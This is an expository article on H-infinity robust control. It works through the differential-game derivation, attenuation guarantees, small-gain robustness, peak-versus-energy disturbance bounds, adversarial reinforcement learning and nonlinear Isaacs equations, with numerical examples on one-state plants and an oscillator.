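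The terms quadratic in w are wᵀ(P − γ²I)w, where I is the identity matrix. If P is below γ²I, meaning that every eigenvalue of P is smaller than γ², these terms are negative and the maximum is finite. If P has an eigenvalue above γ², a push in the corresponding direction adds more to the later cost than the penalty γ²wᵀw subtracts, so the adversary can increase the total without limit by pushing harder.

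When the condition holds, the best reply is w = (γ²I − P)⁻¹Py, and the adversary's maximum is yᵀMy with

M = P + P(γ²I − P)⁻¹P.

The controller now faces an ordinary LQR step with the larger matrix M in place of P. Its best move is

u = −(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMAx.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, write the solution in this form. Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, use an equivalent one that is convenient for computing P backwards from the last step:

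P(t) = Q + AᵀP(t+1)Λ⁻¹A, with Λ = I + (BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²I)P(t+1).

In their form, the strategies are u = −R⁻¹BᵀP(t+1)Λ⁻¹Ax and w = γ⁻²P(t+1)Λ⁻¹Ax, and the state moves to Λ⁻¹Ax when both players use them.

Take x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a cost of x² + u² − γ²w² per step and no weight on the final state. The recursion is

p(t) = 1 + p(t+1)/[1 + (1 − 1/γ²)p(t+1)].

At γ = 2, working backwards from the end gives 0, 1, 1.57, 1.72 and 1.75, eventually settling at 1.76. All these values are well below γ² = 4, so the condition holds throughout. The controller's gain settles at 0.76, compared with 0.62 for LQR.

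At γ² = 1.5, the sequence starts 0, 1, 1.75. With three moves left, each unit of squared push subtracts 1.5 from the adversary's objective and adds 1.75, so the objective has no finite maximum. The inequality has to be checked separately because the recursion still converges to a reasonable-looking value, 2.30. For this plant, the inequality holds at every horizon exactly when γ² is at least 2, so γ\* is √2, or about 1.41. As γ falls to this level, the controller's gain rises to 1, which cancels the whole state in a single step.

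The continuous-time equation needs no such inequality. Suppose each move lasts a short time h. A constant push w by the adversary then shifts the state by about hw, which adds roughly h²wᵀPw to the later cost, while the penalty on the push subtracts hγ²|w|². The inequality becomes P < (γ²/h)I, and as h shrinks to zero it excludes only an infinite P. In continuous time, the failure therefore appears as a conjugate point, a time at which P becomes infinite.

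The link between the game and the Riccati equation can also hold when a system's state has infinitely many components, such as the temperature at every point of a rod. *Stochastic Bounded Real Lemma and H∞ Control of Difference Systems* (2026) proves a version for discrete-time random systems in Hilbert spaces, which can represent such states. In this setting, linear feedback can bring the H-infinity norm below γ exactly when a backward Riccati equation has a solution.

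### What each player knows

The derivation assumed that the controller sees the state at every moment. In open-loop play, both players instead choose their whole signals in advance. Bernhard shows that a saddle point then exists if and only if the Riccati equation still has a solution over the whole horizon after the controller's term, −PBBᵀP, is removed. The term drops out because a control signal fixed in advance cannot reduce the plant's response to a disturbance that is not yet known.

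For the unstable one-state plant at γ = 2, the reduced equation is dp/ds = 1 + 2p + p²/4, and its solution becomes infinite at s = 1.52. Open-loop play therefore has a saddle point only in games shorter than 1.52, whereas state feedback has one at every horizon. Raising γ extends the open-loop limit but cannot remove it, because without feedback the effect of even a small disturbance eventually grows large.

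*On the Value of Two-person Zero-sum Linear Quadratic Differential Games* (Zhang, Deng and Xi, 2005) uses the same plant to show how much the cost can depend on which player commits first. The game starts from rest, lasts one time unit and has the cost ∫(2x² + u² − w²) dt. If the adversary commits to its signal first, the controller answers with u = −w, the state never moves, and the cost is 0. If the controller commits first, the adversary can add a constant push c, and the cost grows without limit, like 0.52c². With state feedback, the game has a saddle point. The quadratic terms in its Riccati equation cancel, leaving p = e²ˢ − 1, where s is the time remaining, so p is only 6.39 at the start of the game.

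#### A trap for the adversary

On an infinite horizon, reacting to the state can also hurt the adversary. At γ = 2, its strategy for the unstable one-state plant is w = 0.77x. If the controller does nothing in response, the state grows like e^(1.77t), and the adversary is penalized for ever larger pushes. The integrand of J is x² − 4(0.77x)², or about −1.40x², so J falls to minus infinity.

The pair of feedback strategies is therefore not a saddle point if the controller can let the state grow without limit. Bernhard credits this observation to Evangelos Mageirou, who showed that the game still has the value xᵀPx. One way for the adversary to avoid this problem is to fix its signal in advance as w(t) = 0.77x(0)e^(−1.32t), the signal its feedback would have produced against the best controller. Doing nothing is then a bad choice for the controller, because the state grows while the penalty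 on the adversary's signal stays finite. The problem does not affect the attenuation bound, which depends only on the controller's strategy.

#### Seeing the opponent's current move

In continuous time, letting the controller also measure the disturbance as it arrives does not lower γ\*. Doyle and colleagues found that if a controller using both x and w can achieve a level strictly below γ, so can one using x alone. The extra measurement can still help at γ\* itself. For the unstable one-state plant, the rule u = −2x − w cancels every disturbance, so from rest the state stays at zero and the output is just the control. The worst-case gain is then exactly 1, without unbounded feedback.

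In discrete time, measuring the disturbance does lower γ\*. For the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), a controller that measures w(t) before choosing u(t) can use u = −x − w and reach a worst-case gain of 1. A controller that measures only x(t) can do no better than √2, because it responds to each disturbance one step late. In continuous time this delay shrinks to zero.

The discrete cost also contains a term that multiplies the players' moves together, 2uᵀBᵀPw. *Discrete-time linear-quadratic dynamic games* identifies such products as the complication that separates these games from continuous-time ones. A product term could make the order of moves matter. But when P is below γ²I, the one-step cost curves upwards in u and downwards in w, so it has a saddle point and both orders give the same value. The adversary described by Lee and colleagues sees the controller's move before choosing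 its own, but at any γ that passes the test, it gains nothing from this if the controller plays its best strategy.

### A price or a budget?

In the hard-constrained game, the designer limits the energy of the adversary's disturbance to a fixed α instead of penalizing it. When the system starts from rest, both games have the same optimal attenuation level. Under a linear controller, scaling the disturbance changes its energy and the output's energy by the same factor, so the worst-case ratio between them is the same for every α.

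From any other starting state, the answer depends on the size of the state relative to the budget. In a one-step game, for example, the controller picks u, the adversary replies with a w satisfying w² ≤ α, and the cost is u² + (x + u + w)². If |x| is at most √α, the best move is u = −x, which cancels the state. If x is larger than √α, the best move is u = −(x + √α)/2. With α = 1 and x = 3, this gives u = −2 and a worst-case cost of 8, compared with 10 for cancelling the state and 8.5 for the LQR move, u = −1.5.

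The adversary's budget can be converted back into a penalty on the disturbance. The penalty weight that makes the adversary use exactly its budget is called a Lagrange multiplier, and here it plays the role of γ². In the one-step game, γ² stays at its lowest admissible value, 1, until |x| reaches √α, and then rises as (1 + |x|/√α)/2. A large starting state therefore calls for a higher γ and a controller closer to LQR, because the adversary's limited budget matters less than the error already present.

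*Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) solves this game for any finite number of steps and any starting state, assuming that the disturbance acts only in directions the control can also reach. At each step, the controller moves first and the adversary responds. Inside an ellipsoid around the origin, the best control is the linear H-infinity feedback. Outside it, the best control is nonlinear in the state, and the controller must recompute the penalty on the disturbance at each newly measured state. This remains easy because it only requires minimizing a convex function of one variable.

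Their companion paper, *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-B* (2026), shows that as the number of steps grows, these solutions converge to a steady-state solution from every starting state for plants that it classifies as nondegenerate. For other plants, they converge in only one region of the state space, so a designer can't always replace a long finite game with an infinite one.

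## What does a given attenuation level guarantee?

When the controller uses the H-infinity feedback for the level γ, u = −BᵀPx, the identity found by completing the square leaves no term that could raise J above x(0)ᵀPx(0). For every time T, therefore,

∫|z|² dt ≤ γ²∫|w|² dt + x(0)ᵀPx(0),

where the integrals run from 0 to T.

The output's energy is at most γ² times the disturbance's energy, plus an allowance for a start away from rest.

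### All disturbances, not only the saddle-point adversary

The derivation assumes nothing about where the disturbance w comes from, so the bound holds for a gust of wind, random noise, or an opponent that remembers the whole game and reacts by a complicated nonlinear rule. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) point out in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that the controller can tolerate nonlinear disturbances even though the adversary's saddle-point strategy is linear in the state.

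Doing well against the saddle-point adversary alone would be a much weaker guarantee. For the unstable one-state plant x' = x + u + w at γ = 2, that adversary plays w = 0.77x. If the system starts from rest, the adversary applies no disturbance, so every controller does well against it. If the system starts from x(0) = 1 with feedback gain k = 2, the adversary raises J only to 5.76, even though this controller's worst-case gain is 2.24, which exceeds the required level of 2. A constant disturbance w = c reveals the failure. The state settles at c, where the output adds 5c² to J per unit of time and the penalty subtracts only 4c², so J grows without limit.

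A finite calculation can still cover every disturbance. For the feedback u = −kx on this plant, look for a positive number p with

1 + k² − 2(k − 1)p + p²/γ² ≤ 0.

If such a p exists, completing the square with px² shows that J is at most p·x(0)² for every disturbance. At γ = 2 and k = 2.5, p = 6 makes the left side of the inequality −1.75, so this controller achieves the attenuation level. At k = 2, the left side never falls below 1, so no p works. The matrix version of this test is called the bounded real lemma. Zhang and colleagues use it to check any given linear feedback by semidefinite programming, a standard kind of convex optimization.

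### The small-gain theorem

The bound also covers many modelling errors, because it covers disturbances that depend on the state. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya (2000) represent a modelling error as an unknown system Δ that takes in the output z and feeds a disturbance back into the plant. They note that such a disturbance can be strongly correlated, so the usual Gaussian noise assumption may not hold.

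Let Δ be stable with a gain of at most δ, and let an outside disturbance d act as well, so that w = Δz + d. Starting from rest,

‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ ≤ γδ‖z‖ + γ‖d‖.

If γδ is less than 1, rearranging gives

‖z‖ ≤ γ‖d‖/(1 − γδ).

(In a careful proof, we first measure the signals up to a finite time T, because we can't assume that ‖z‖ is finite.) This is the small-gain theorem: a loop with gain at most γ stays stable with any stable error whose gain is below 1/γ. The error may be dynamic, time-varying or nonlinear, as Hu and colleagues note. By the last inequality, performance can suffer before stability is lost. With γδ = 0.5, the bound on the effect of d doubles.

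For linear systems, the converse of the theorem also holds. If the loop's gain is above 1/m, some stable error with gain below m destabilizes it. The lecture *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (NASA, 2025) proves this by constructing the error. At a frequency where the loop's gain is above 1/m, the error has the reciprocal gain and just enough phase shift for a sine wave to return unchanged after one trip round the loop, so the wave never dies out. Engineers can build such an error from a constant gain and a time delay, and insert it into a detailed simulation to see its effect.

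For the one-state plant, take errors of the form w = ax + bu. The true plant is then

x' = (1 + a)x + (1 + b)u,

where a is the error in the growth rate and b is the error in the actuator's strength. The gain of this error is √(a² + b²). With u = −kx, the state stops decaying once a − kb reaches k − 1, and the smallest error that does this has gain

(k − 1)/√(1 + k²),

which is the reciprocal of the closed loop's H-infinity norm.

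| Controller | Tolerance guaranteed by γ | Smallest destabilizing error | Growth-rate error alone | Loss of actuator strength alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR (k = 2.41) | none | 0.54 | 1.41 | 59% |
| γ = 2 (k = 3.10) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 2.10 | 68% |
| γ = 1.2 (k = 7.01) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 6.01 | 86% |

The third column exceeds the second because each controller's actual worst-case gain is lower than the γ in its design. For LQR, the smallest destabilizing error turns the plant into x' = 1.21x + 0.5u. Halving the actuator's strength would be harmless by itself, consistent with LQR's known margins, but here the state also grows 21% faster than the model predicts.

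No controller for this plant can tolerate every error of gain 1, because one such error, a = 0, b = −1, disconnects the actuator and leaves an unstable plant with no feedback. This also shows why the plant's optimal attenuation level is γ\* = 1.

### γ as the price of disturbance

A lower γ reduces the adversary's penalty for using disturbance energy. For the one-state plant with x(0) = 1, the adversary's best play at γ = 2 is w(t) = 0.77e^(−1.32t), which has an energy of 0.227. The energy of the best play rises to 10.4 at γ = 1.2 and to 190 at γ = 1.05.

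Suppose the designer knows, as in the hard-constrained game, that the disturbance's energy will not exceed 0.227. The bound for γ = 2 then limits the cost ∫|z|² dt to 3.10 + 4 × 0.227, or about 4.0. No controller can guarantee less, because the adversary could commit in advance to the signal above and force a cost of 4.0. If the energy limit rises slightly, the lowest cost a controller can guarantee rises by γ² = 4 per unit of extra energy, so γ² is the Lagrange multiplier for the energy limit.

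Mannini and Rawlings trace this use of γ to George Zames's work on H-infinity control and find it largely absent from the game-theoretic papers of the 1960s and 1970s. They add that Zames's formulation also led later research to focus on systems that start from rest. This focus hides the link between γ and the budget, which appears only when the system starts away from rest. For x(0) = 1, a budget of 0.227 requires γ = 2, and a budget of 10.4 requires γ = 1.2.

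### Keeping the same level on an inexact plant

The small-gain theorem guarantees stability under a model error, but the bound on the gain rises from γ to γ/(1 − γδ). A designer relying on this theorem would have to aim for a level below γ on the model to guarantee γ on the real plant.

Pan and Başar (1994), in *Robustness of Minimax Controllers to Nonlinear Perturbations*, showed that this extra step is unnecessary when the errors are small enough. They added unknown nonlinear terms, scaled by a small number ε, to a linear plant and its cost. The terms in the dynamics could grow at most linearly in the state, the control and the disturbance. A controller that measures the full state and is designed for a level γ above γ\* achieves the same γ on the perturbed plant for every ε below a computable threshold. On an infinite horizon, the perturbed plant's optimal level approaches that of the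 linear model as ε goes to zero.

The proof uses the slack in the original design, such as the difference between the level 2 and the actual worst-case gain of 1.55 for the one-state plant. Pan and Başar add a small term δI to the equation for the closed loop's worst-case cost and solve for a slightly larger P. Completing the square with the new P gives an extra −δ|x|², which outweighs the total contribution of the unknown terms when ε is small.

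The computed thresholds for ε can be tiny. In an example with one state and noisy measurements, where γ\* is 1.823, the threshold is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at γ = 1.83, 3 × 10⁻⁵ at γ = 2 and 0.003 at γ = 3. These are lower bounds on the true tolerance, which may be much larger. In a second example, with a nonlinear plant, the threshold at γ = 2 is 0.117, but the controller still performed very well in simulations with ε = 0.2.

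Pan and Başar conclude that a larger γ makes the design more robust, while Hu and colleagues describe a smaller γ as more robust. Both are right, because they measure different things. When only the growth rate of the one-state plant is wrong, the controller designed for a smaller γ exceeds its attenuation level at a smaller error but remains stable under a larger one. The controller for γ = 2 keeps its worst-case gain below 2 until the error reaches 0.47, and it remains stable until the error reaches 2.10. The controller for γ = 1.2 exceeds its level at an error of 0.11 but remains stable up to 6.01.

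If the game has a finite horizon and the measurements are noisy, the controller for the linear model may fail to achieve the attenuation level γ, no matter how small ε is. A designer can fix this by treating the initial state estimate as less reliable than it is.

### What the level does not cover

#### Errors larger than assumed

A model error can be small for slow signals and large for fast ones. If the model leaves out an actuator delay h, the difference between u(t − h) and u(t) is twice as large as u for some fast signals, well above any tolerance in the table. The LQR controller for the one-state plant stays stable for delays up to 0.52 time units. The limit falls to 0.42 for the γ = 2 controller and 0.21 for the γ = 1.2 controller, because their higher feedback gains make the loop unstable at shorter delays. A lower γ therefore makes this plant more tolerant of errors in its growth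 rate but less tolerant of delay.

Designers deal with this by specifying how large the error may be at each frequency and including that weight in the H-infinity norm. In an example from NASA, the assumed error is 10% at low frequencies and rises above 2 radians per second. A slow controller has a weighted norm of 0.3, so it tolerates errors 3.3 times as large as assumed. A controller with five times the bandwidth has a weighted norm of 1.4, and an error 0.70 times the assumed size makes it oscillate. Yet its phase margin, a traditional measure of how much extra lag a loop can tolerate, is 76 degrees, which looks safe. If the designer underestimates the error at some frequency, a loop that passes the weighted test may still be unstable.

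#### Actuators that reach their limits

The linear theory assumes that the actuator can deliver any input. If u must instead stay between −1 and 1 in the one-state plant, even full control effort cannot stop x from growing once it exceeds 1. A disturbance of size 2 lasting one time unit takes the state from rest to at least e − 1, or about 1.72, whatever the controller does. The disturbance has an energy of 4, but the output's energy is infinite, so no finite level γ holds for all disturbances.

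Designing for a lower γ does not remove the saturation problem, and it can allow a smaller disturbance to saturate the control input. Without saturation, a disturbance of energy 1 can drive the input to a peak of 1.51 under the γ = 2 controller and 2.02 under the γ = 1.2 controller. *Respect the unstable* (Stein, 2003) discusses unstable plants with saturated inputs and reports that inadequate control systems in such cases have led to deaths.

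#### Disturbances that never stop

A steady wind or a constant hum has infinite energy over an infinite time, so the right side of the guarantee is infinite and the inequality places no limit on the output. The inequality still holds up to each finite time T, so it limits the output's long-run average power. A useful limit on the output's peak under such a disturbance requires a different kind of bound.

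Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, object to the energy budget for another reason. An adversary with one budget for the whole game can save energy and use it when it does the most damage, but weather and measurement noise are not timed to do the most damage. Mannini and Rawlings consider a separate limit at each time step more suitable for most practical disturbances, and show that it leads to a controller that is nonlinear in the state.

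#### Errors with a known structure

The small-gain theorem covers every error below a given gain, including errors that could not occur in the real plant. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* notes that the theorem does not use any special structure in the uncertainty. If the actuator's strength is known exactly, the LQR controller tolerates a growth-rate error of up to 1.41, but the theorem guarantees stability only up to 0.54, so a designer who relies on it might reject a safe controller.

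With several inputs, the theorem also covers errors that make a command in one channel affect the others. NASA applies it to a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two inputs and finds a tolerance of 0.0995, so an error of about 10% can destabilize the satellite. The loop is also sensitive to simultaneous errors in the two channels when neither channel affects the other, so including cross-channel errors does not alone explain the low tolerance.

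## Does it matter whether disturbances are limited in energy or in size?

The distinction matters most when the output must never cross a limit, such as the edge of a road or the rated pressure of a tank. An H-infinity controller limits the output's energy or average power, but a signal with low average power can still have high peaks.

### Energy, power and peak

The energy of a steady wind of strength c grows without limit, but its average power (energy per unit of time) stays at c². Dividing the H-infinity guarantee by T gives

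(1/T)∫|z|² dt ≤ γ²(1/T)∫|w|² dt + x(0)ᵀPx(0)/T.

The last term goes to zero as T grows, so γ² also bounds the ratio of average powers. For the one-state plant with the γ = 2 controller, a steady wind of strength 1 produces an output with average power 2.41, within the bound of 4. Lee and colleagues state the H-infinity problem in terms of average power from the start, limiting the adversary's average power to at most ε.

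A limit on average power still lets the adversary concentrate its disturbance in occasional large pushes. In discrete time, an average power of 1 allows one push of size 10 every 100 steps. A peak limit, such as |w(t)| ≤ 1, rules out pushes that large but allows the adversary to push at full strength forever.

The measure that suits a peak-limited adversary is the peak gain, or peak-to-peak gain: the largest ratio of the output's peak to the disturbance's peak. Let h(s) be the impulse response, meaning the output s time units after a very brief unit push. A linear system that starts from rest adds up the effects of all past pushes:

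z(t) = ∫h(s)w(t − s) ds.

If |w| never exceeds 1, then |z(t)| is at most ∫|h(s)| ds, where h is the impulse response. The adversary can come arbitrarily close to this bound by setting w(t − s) to the sign of h(s), so that every past disturbance increases z(t). The peak gain is therefore this integral.

For the one-state plant under u = −kx, the response to a brief push decays without changing sign, so a constant push is the worst disturbance by either measure, and both gains equal √(1 + k²)/(k − 1). The two gains can differ in systems where this response changes sign.

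### A lightly damped oscillator

Consider a weight on a spring with a little friction,

x'' + 0.2x' + x = w,

where the output is the position x. After a brief push, the weight swings back and forth, crossing its resting position every 3.16 time units, and each swing is 27% smaller than the one before.

A sine-wave disturbance of amplitude 1 and frequency ω eventually makes the position swing with amplitude 1/√((1 − ω²)² + 0.04ω²). The H-infinity norm is the largest value of this amplitude, 5.03, which occurs at ω = 0.99, close to the natural frequency.

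The peak gain is the total area of the swings in the impulse response. The first swing has an area of 1.7292, and each later swing has 0.7292 times the area of the one before, so the total is 1.7292/(1 − 0.7292), or 6.39. A disturbance that switches between 1 and −1 every 3.16 time units approaches this gain. Starting from rest, it takes ten swings, or about 32 time units, to bring the position to 6.12.

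| Disturbance with peak 1 | Largest position | Average power of w | Long-run average power of x | Ratio of powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push | 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sine wave near resonance | 5.03 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 25.3 |
| Square wave | 6.39 | 1 | 20.4 | 20.4 |

The square wave produces the higher peak because it contains a sine wave of amplitude 4/π, about 1.27, at its own frequency. The rest of the square wave consists of faster sine waves, which use power but barely move the weight, so the plain sine wave moves the weight more per unit of power. If there is a wall at 5.5, a designer who reads 5.03 as a limit on the position would wrongly conclude that no disturbance of peak 1 can push the weight into it.

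An adversary with an energy budget of 16.3 could also bring the position to 6.39, but it would have to push with a force of up to 2.2, which exceeds the peak limit.

Engineers studied this kind of problem long before H-infinity control. Mannini and Rawlings cite an early paper by the Soviet scientist Boris Bulgakov on how disturbances accumulate in linear oscillating systems.

### How far apart can the two gains be?

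With one disturbance and one output, the H-infinity norm never exceeds the peak gain, because a sine wave is a peak-limited disturbance. Boyd and Doyle (1987), in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems*, proved that the peak gain of a system with n states is at most 2n + 1 times its H-infinity norm. They credit the continuous-time version to Gohberg and Doyle.

For the oscillator, the bound allows a peak gain of up to 25.1, far above the actual 6.39. But some systems do reach the bound. Take the filter

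y' = −y + w, z = 2y − w.

This one-state filter leaves the amplitude of every sine wave unchanged, so its H-infinity norm is 1. If w is held at 1 until the output y settles at 1, and then switched to −1, y jumps from 1 to 3, which equals 2n + 1 for n = 1 state.

Boyd and Doyle conclude that H-infinity-optimal controllers cannot have very large peak gains. Their bound is reassuring for small systems, but for a closed loop with 50 states, including the controller's, it allows a peak gain 101 times the H-infinity norm.

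### Designing for the peak

Vidyasagar (1986), in *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, posed the problem of minimizing the output's peak directly. The disturbance is any signal of amplitude at most 1, passed through a stable filter that represents what the designer knows about the disturbance. Munther Dahleh and J. B. Pearson published a solution in 1987. The method is called L1-optimal control, after the L1 norm, which is the integral (or, in discrete time, the sum) of absolute values.

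In discrete time, the designer can first choose the closed loop's response to a single unit push, then work out the controller that produces it. Let φ(1), φ(2), … be the outputs at the steps after the push. The designer minimizes |φ(1)| + |φ(2)| + …, subject to linear equations describing what feedback cannot change. This optimization problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly when it has finitely many variables.

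An example from Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh (1991), in *State Feedback l1-Optimal Controllers can be Dynamic*, shows how the equations work. The push reaches the output one step later whatever the controller does, so φ(1) = 1. The plant also has a zero of the kind that limited feedback in Zames's analysis. In one version of the plant, this zero requires

1 + (2/3)φ(2) + (2/3)²φ(3) + (2/3)³φ(4) + … = 0.

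The cheapest solution uses only φ(2), which has the largest coefficient. Setting φ(2) = −1.5 gives a peak gain of 2.5.

A small change in the plant changes the 2/3 in the first equation to 0.676 and adds a second equation of the same form, with 0.98 in that place. The best response is then 1, −1.49, nine steps of zero, and a final 0.578 at step 12, for a peak gain of 3.07. The late correction is efficient because it helps satisfy the second equation, where its weight is 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.80, and barely affects the first, where its weight is 0.676¹¹ ≈ 0.013.

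This solution is awkward to implement. The plant has three states, and feedback that depends only on the current state can't produce a response that lasts 12 steps and then stops. The controller needs nine extra states as memory, even though it measures the plant's full state, whereas H-infinity state feedback needs no memory.

As the plant's parameter approaches the value at which the second equation disappears, the memory the controller needs grows without limit. Beyond that value, the controller needs no memory, and the best peak gain drops abruptly from about 3 to 2.5. At another value, a controller with memory and one without are equally good.

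Also limiting the control effort generally makes the linear program infinite. Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh solved one such case exactly. Giving the control input a weight of 0.1 reduced its peak gain from 64.3 to 42.7 and raised the output's peak gain only from 4.21 to 4.27.

Later work also designed the response first. *System Level Synthesis* (2019) optimizes the responses of the state and the control input together, so the energy and peak problems have the same linear constraints and differ only in what they minimize. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) applies the approach to controllers that learn while they operate. It shows that limiting the total size of the response is enough to make learning possible, without limiting the controller's memory or requiring the effects of a disturbance to fade at a set rate.

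### Computing the peak gain

Even for a fixed controller, the peak gain takes more computation than the H-infinity norm. Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992), in *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems*, add up a finite number of terms of the impulse response and bound the remainder from above and below. The more slowly the response dies out, the more terms they need. Getting within 1% of the oscillator's peak gain requires summing over 15 swings, or 147 with a tenth of the friction. For the H-infinity norm, they cite methods whose computational effort depends only on the number of states and the required accuracy.

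A designer who needs only an upper bound can avoid the sum. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) lists matrix inequalities for this purpose. They look for an energy-like function V = xᵀPx that obeys

dV/dt ≤ −rV + ε|w|²

for some positive numbers r and ε. If |w| never exceeds 1, V cannot rise above ε/r once it is below that level, so the state stays inside an ellipsoid, and the largest output within the ellipsoid bounds the peak. (Safety methods for nonlinear systems also look for sets that no allowed disturbance can make the state leave.) For the oscillator, the best bound of this kind is 7.10, about 11% too high.

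Peak bounds are useful in model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and must respect limits at every moment. *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals* (2025) plans with a simplified model and uses a peak-to-peak bound to calculate how far its predictions could be from the full model's. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) gives matrix inequalities for the H-infinity norm, the energy-to-peak gain and the peak-to-peak gain in one framework, so a designer can limit different outputs in different ways.

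For some nonlinear systems, linear programming is enough to find feedback that limits how far apart two disturbances can drive the same system, relative to the difference between the disturbances (*Incremental Peak-to-Peak Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-Time Positive Lur'e Systems*, 2025).

### Noise and an adversary together

Real disturbances often combine ordinary noise with something worse, so Lee and colleagues model them as random noise plus an adversary with limited average power. The adversary sees each noise shock as it arrives and can push in the same direction. The best controller is the H-infinity feedback for some level γ, and a bisection search finds the γ at which the adversary's average power equals its limit.

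For the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with noise of variance 1, the best choice against an adversary with an average power of 0.06 is γ = 3, with a feedback gain of 0.67. If the adversary's average power is 0.76, the best choice is γ = 2, with a gain of 0.76. The choice depends on how strong the adversary is relative to the noise. Without noise, and starting from rest, the power limit would not affect the choice of controller.

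*Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) combines the two differently, using separate performance outputs for white noise and for an energy-limited adversary.

### What learned adversaries are allowed to do

Most adversaries in reinforcement learning are limited in the peak size of their disturbances. Pinto and colleagues set their adversary's strength by limiting the force it can apply. With no force, their method reduces to ordinary training, while an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing its task. The adversary in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds an error of at most ε to each component of the agent's action. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the error in each number the agent observes in the same way.

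A limit at each step is easy to enforce by clipping the adversary's output. It also adds nothing to the state of the Markov decision process. With an energy budget for the whole episode, the state would have to include the remaining budget, because the adversary's best move would depend on it. Penalizing disturbance energy instead of capping it avoids this. An earlier method by Lee and Lee added a quadratic penalty on the disturbance to the reward and adjusted the penalty's weight during training.

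These adversaries do not fit L1 control exactly either, because they usually try to lower the total reward rather than cause one high peak. Suppose an adversary with a peak limit of 1 wants to maximize the oscillator's average power. The disturbance's average power is then also at most 1, so the H-infinity bound limits the position's average power to 25.3. But reaching that bound would take a sine wave with a peak of 1.41, which exceeds the adversary's limit. The square wave achieves 20.4.

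Bounds transfer this easily only because the oscillator is linear. They do not for the one-state plant when its actuator is again limited to forces between −1 and 1 and the feedback is u = −3x within those limits. If the state starts from rest and the disturbance never exceeds 0.5 in size, the state stays within 0.25 of zero forever, even if the disturbance has infinite energy. Yet the single push of size 2 described earlier, with an energy of only 4, drives the state so far that no controller can bring it back. A neural-network policy is also nonlinear, so success against persistent small pushes does not show that it would survive one large push.

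## What happens when the system is nonlinear?

When the plant is nonlinear, the rules of the game stay the same, but its value is no longer a quadratic function of the state, so no matrix P can describe it. The designer has to find the whole function V by solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation instead of the Riccati equation.

### The equation behind the Riccati equation

Let the plant be x' = f(x) + u + w, where f is any smooth function with f(0) = 0, and keep the output z = (x, u). Over an infinite horizon V does not depend on time. If s stands for its slope dV/dx, Isaacs's equation reads

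min over u, max over w of [x² + u² − γ²w² + s(f(x) + u + w)] = 0.

The controller's best move is u = −s/2 and the adversary's is w = s/(2γ²). Substituting both gives

x² + s·f(x) − ¼(1 − 1/γ²)s² = 0.

For the earlier plant, f(x) = x. If we try V = px², then s = 2px. Substituting these and dividing by x² gives the Riccati equation, 1 + 2p − p²(1 − 1/γ²) = 0.

With one state, the equation is still easy to solve, because at each x it is an ordinary quadratic in s. Take f(x) = x³ and γ = 2. The root that makes V positive gives the controller

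u = −(4/3)[x³ + x√(x⁴ + 3/4)].

Linearizing the system at zero removes the x³ term, and the Riccati equation then gives u = −1.15x. Near zero, the two controllers give nearly the same input. Beyond |x| = 1.07, the cubic term exceeds the linear feedback, and the state diverges even without a disturbance. A disturbance with energy just above 4/3 can push the state past this threshold from rest.

A compromise between the two is to build V as a power series, a method van der Schaft (1992) recalls in *L2-Gain Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Nonlinear State Feedback H∞ Control*. The Riccati equation gives the quadratic term, and each higher term then follows from a linear equation. For this plant, the first correction adds −1.33x³ to the feedback.

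| Controller | Largest size of x at which level 2 holds | Largest start from which the state returns to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.625 | 1.07 |
| Linear plus cubic term | 1.22 | no limit |
| Exact solution | no limit | no limit |

The first column of numbers shows where an adversary could hold the state constant and make J grow forever. For example, at x = 1.5 under the controller with the cubic term, the adversary causes a cost larger than its penalty.

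### What a smooth solution proves

For plants of the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u + k(x)w with many states, van der Schaft proved that a smooth solution V is enough. If V is nonnegative and zero at rest, completing the square works as it did for linear plants, with V(x) in place of xᵀPx. The resulting feedback guarantees

∫|z|² dt ≤ γ²∫|w|² dt + V(x(0))

for every disturbance. The designer does not even need to solve the equation exactly. A function V that makes the left side zero or negative gives the same bound, so an approximate solution can still be a valid proof if someone checks the inequality at every state.

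The H-infinity norm is defined for transfer functions, which nonlinear systems don't have, so van der Schaft describes this bound as a limit on "gain" instead. The bound alone does not imply stability, so he adds the condition that the output can stay at zero only if the state is at rest. The undisturbed system is then stable near rest. If V also grows without limit in every direction, the state returns to rest from any starting point.

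The difficulty is finding V. If a linear controller achieves a level below γ on the linearized plant and stabilizes it, then a smooth V exists in some region around the rest point, but the theorem does not give the region's size. Van der Schaft shows how small it can be with the plant

x' = u + xw,

in which the state multiplies the disturbance. At x = 0 the disturbance has no effect, so the linearized plant has γ\* = 0 and appears to allow any level at all. The nonlinear equation, however, has a solution only for |x| < γ, with the feedback

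u = −x/√(1 − x²/γ²).

The gain grows without bound as |x| approaches γ. When |x| > γ, the adversary is the stronger player. If the controller pushes with strength u, the adversary can cancel the push with w = −u/x, which subtracts γ²u²/x² from the cost, less than the u² that the push adds. The adversary can therefore hold the state still forever, so J grows without limit. As γ falls towards zero, the region in which the guarantee holds shrinks to a point.

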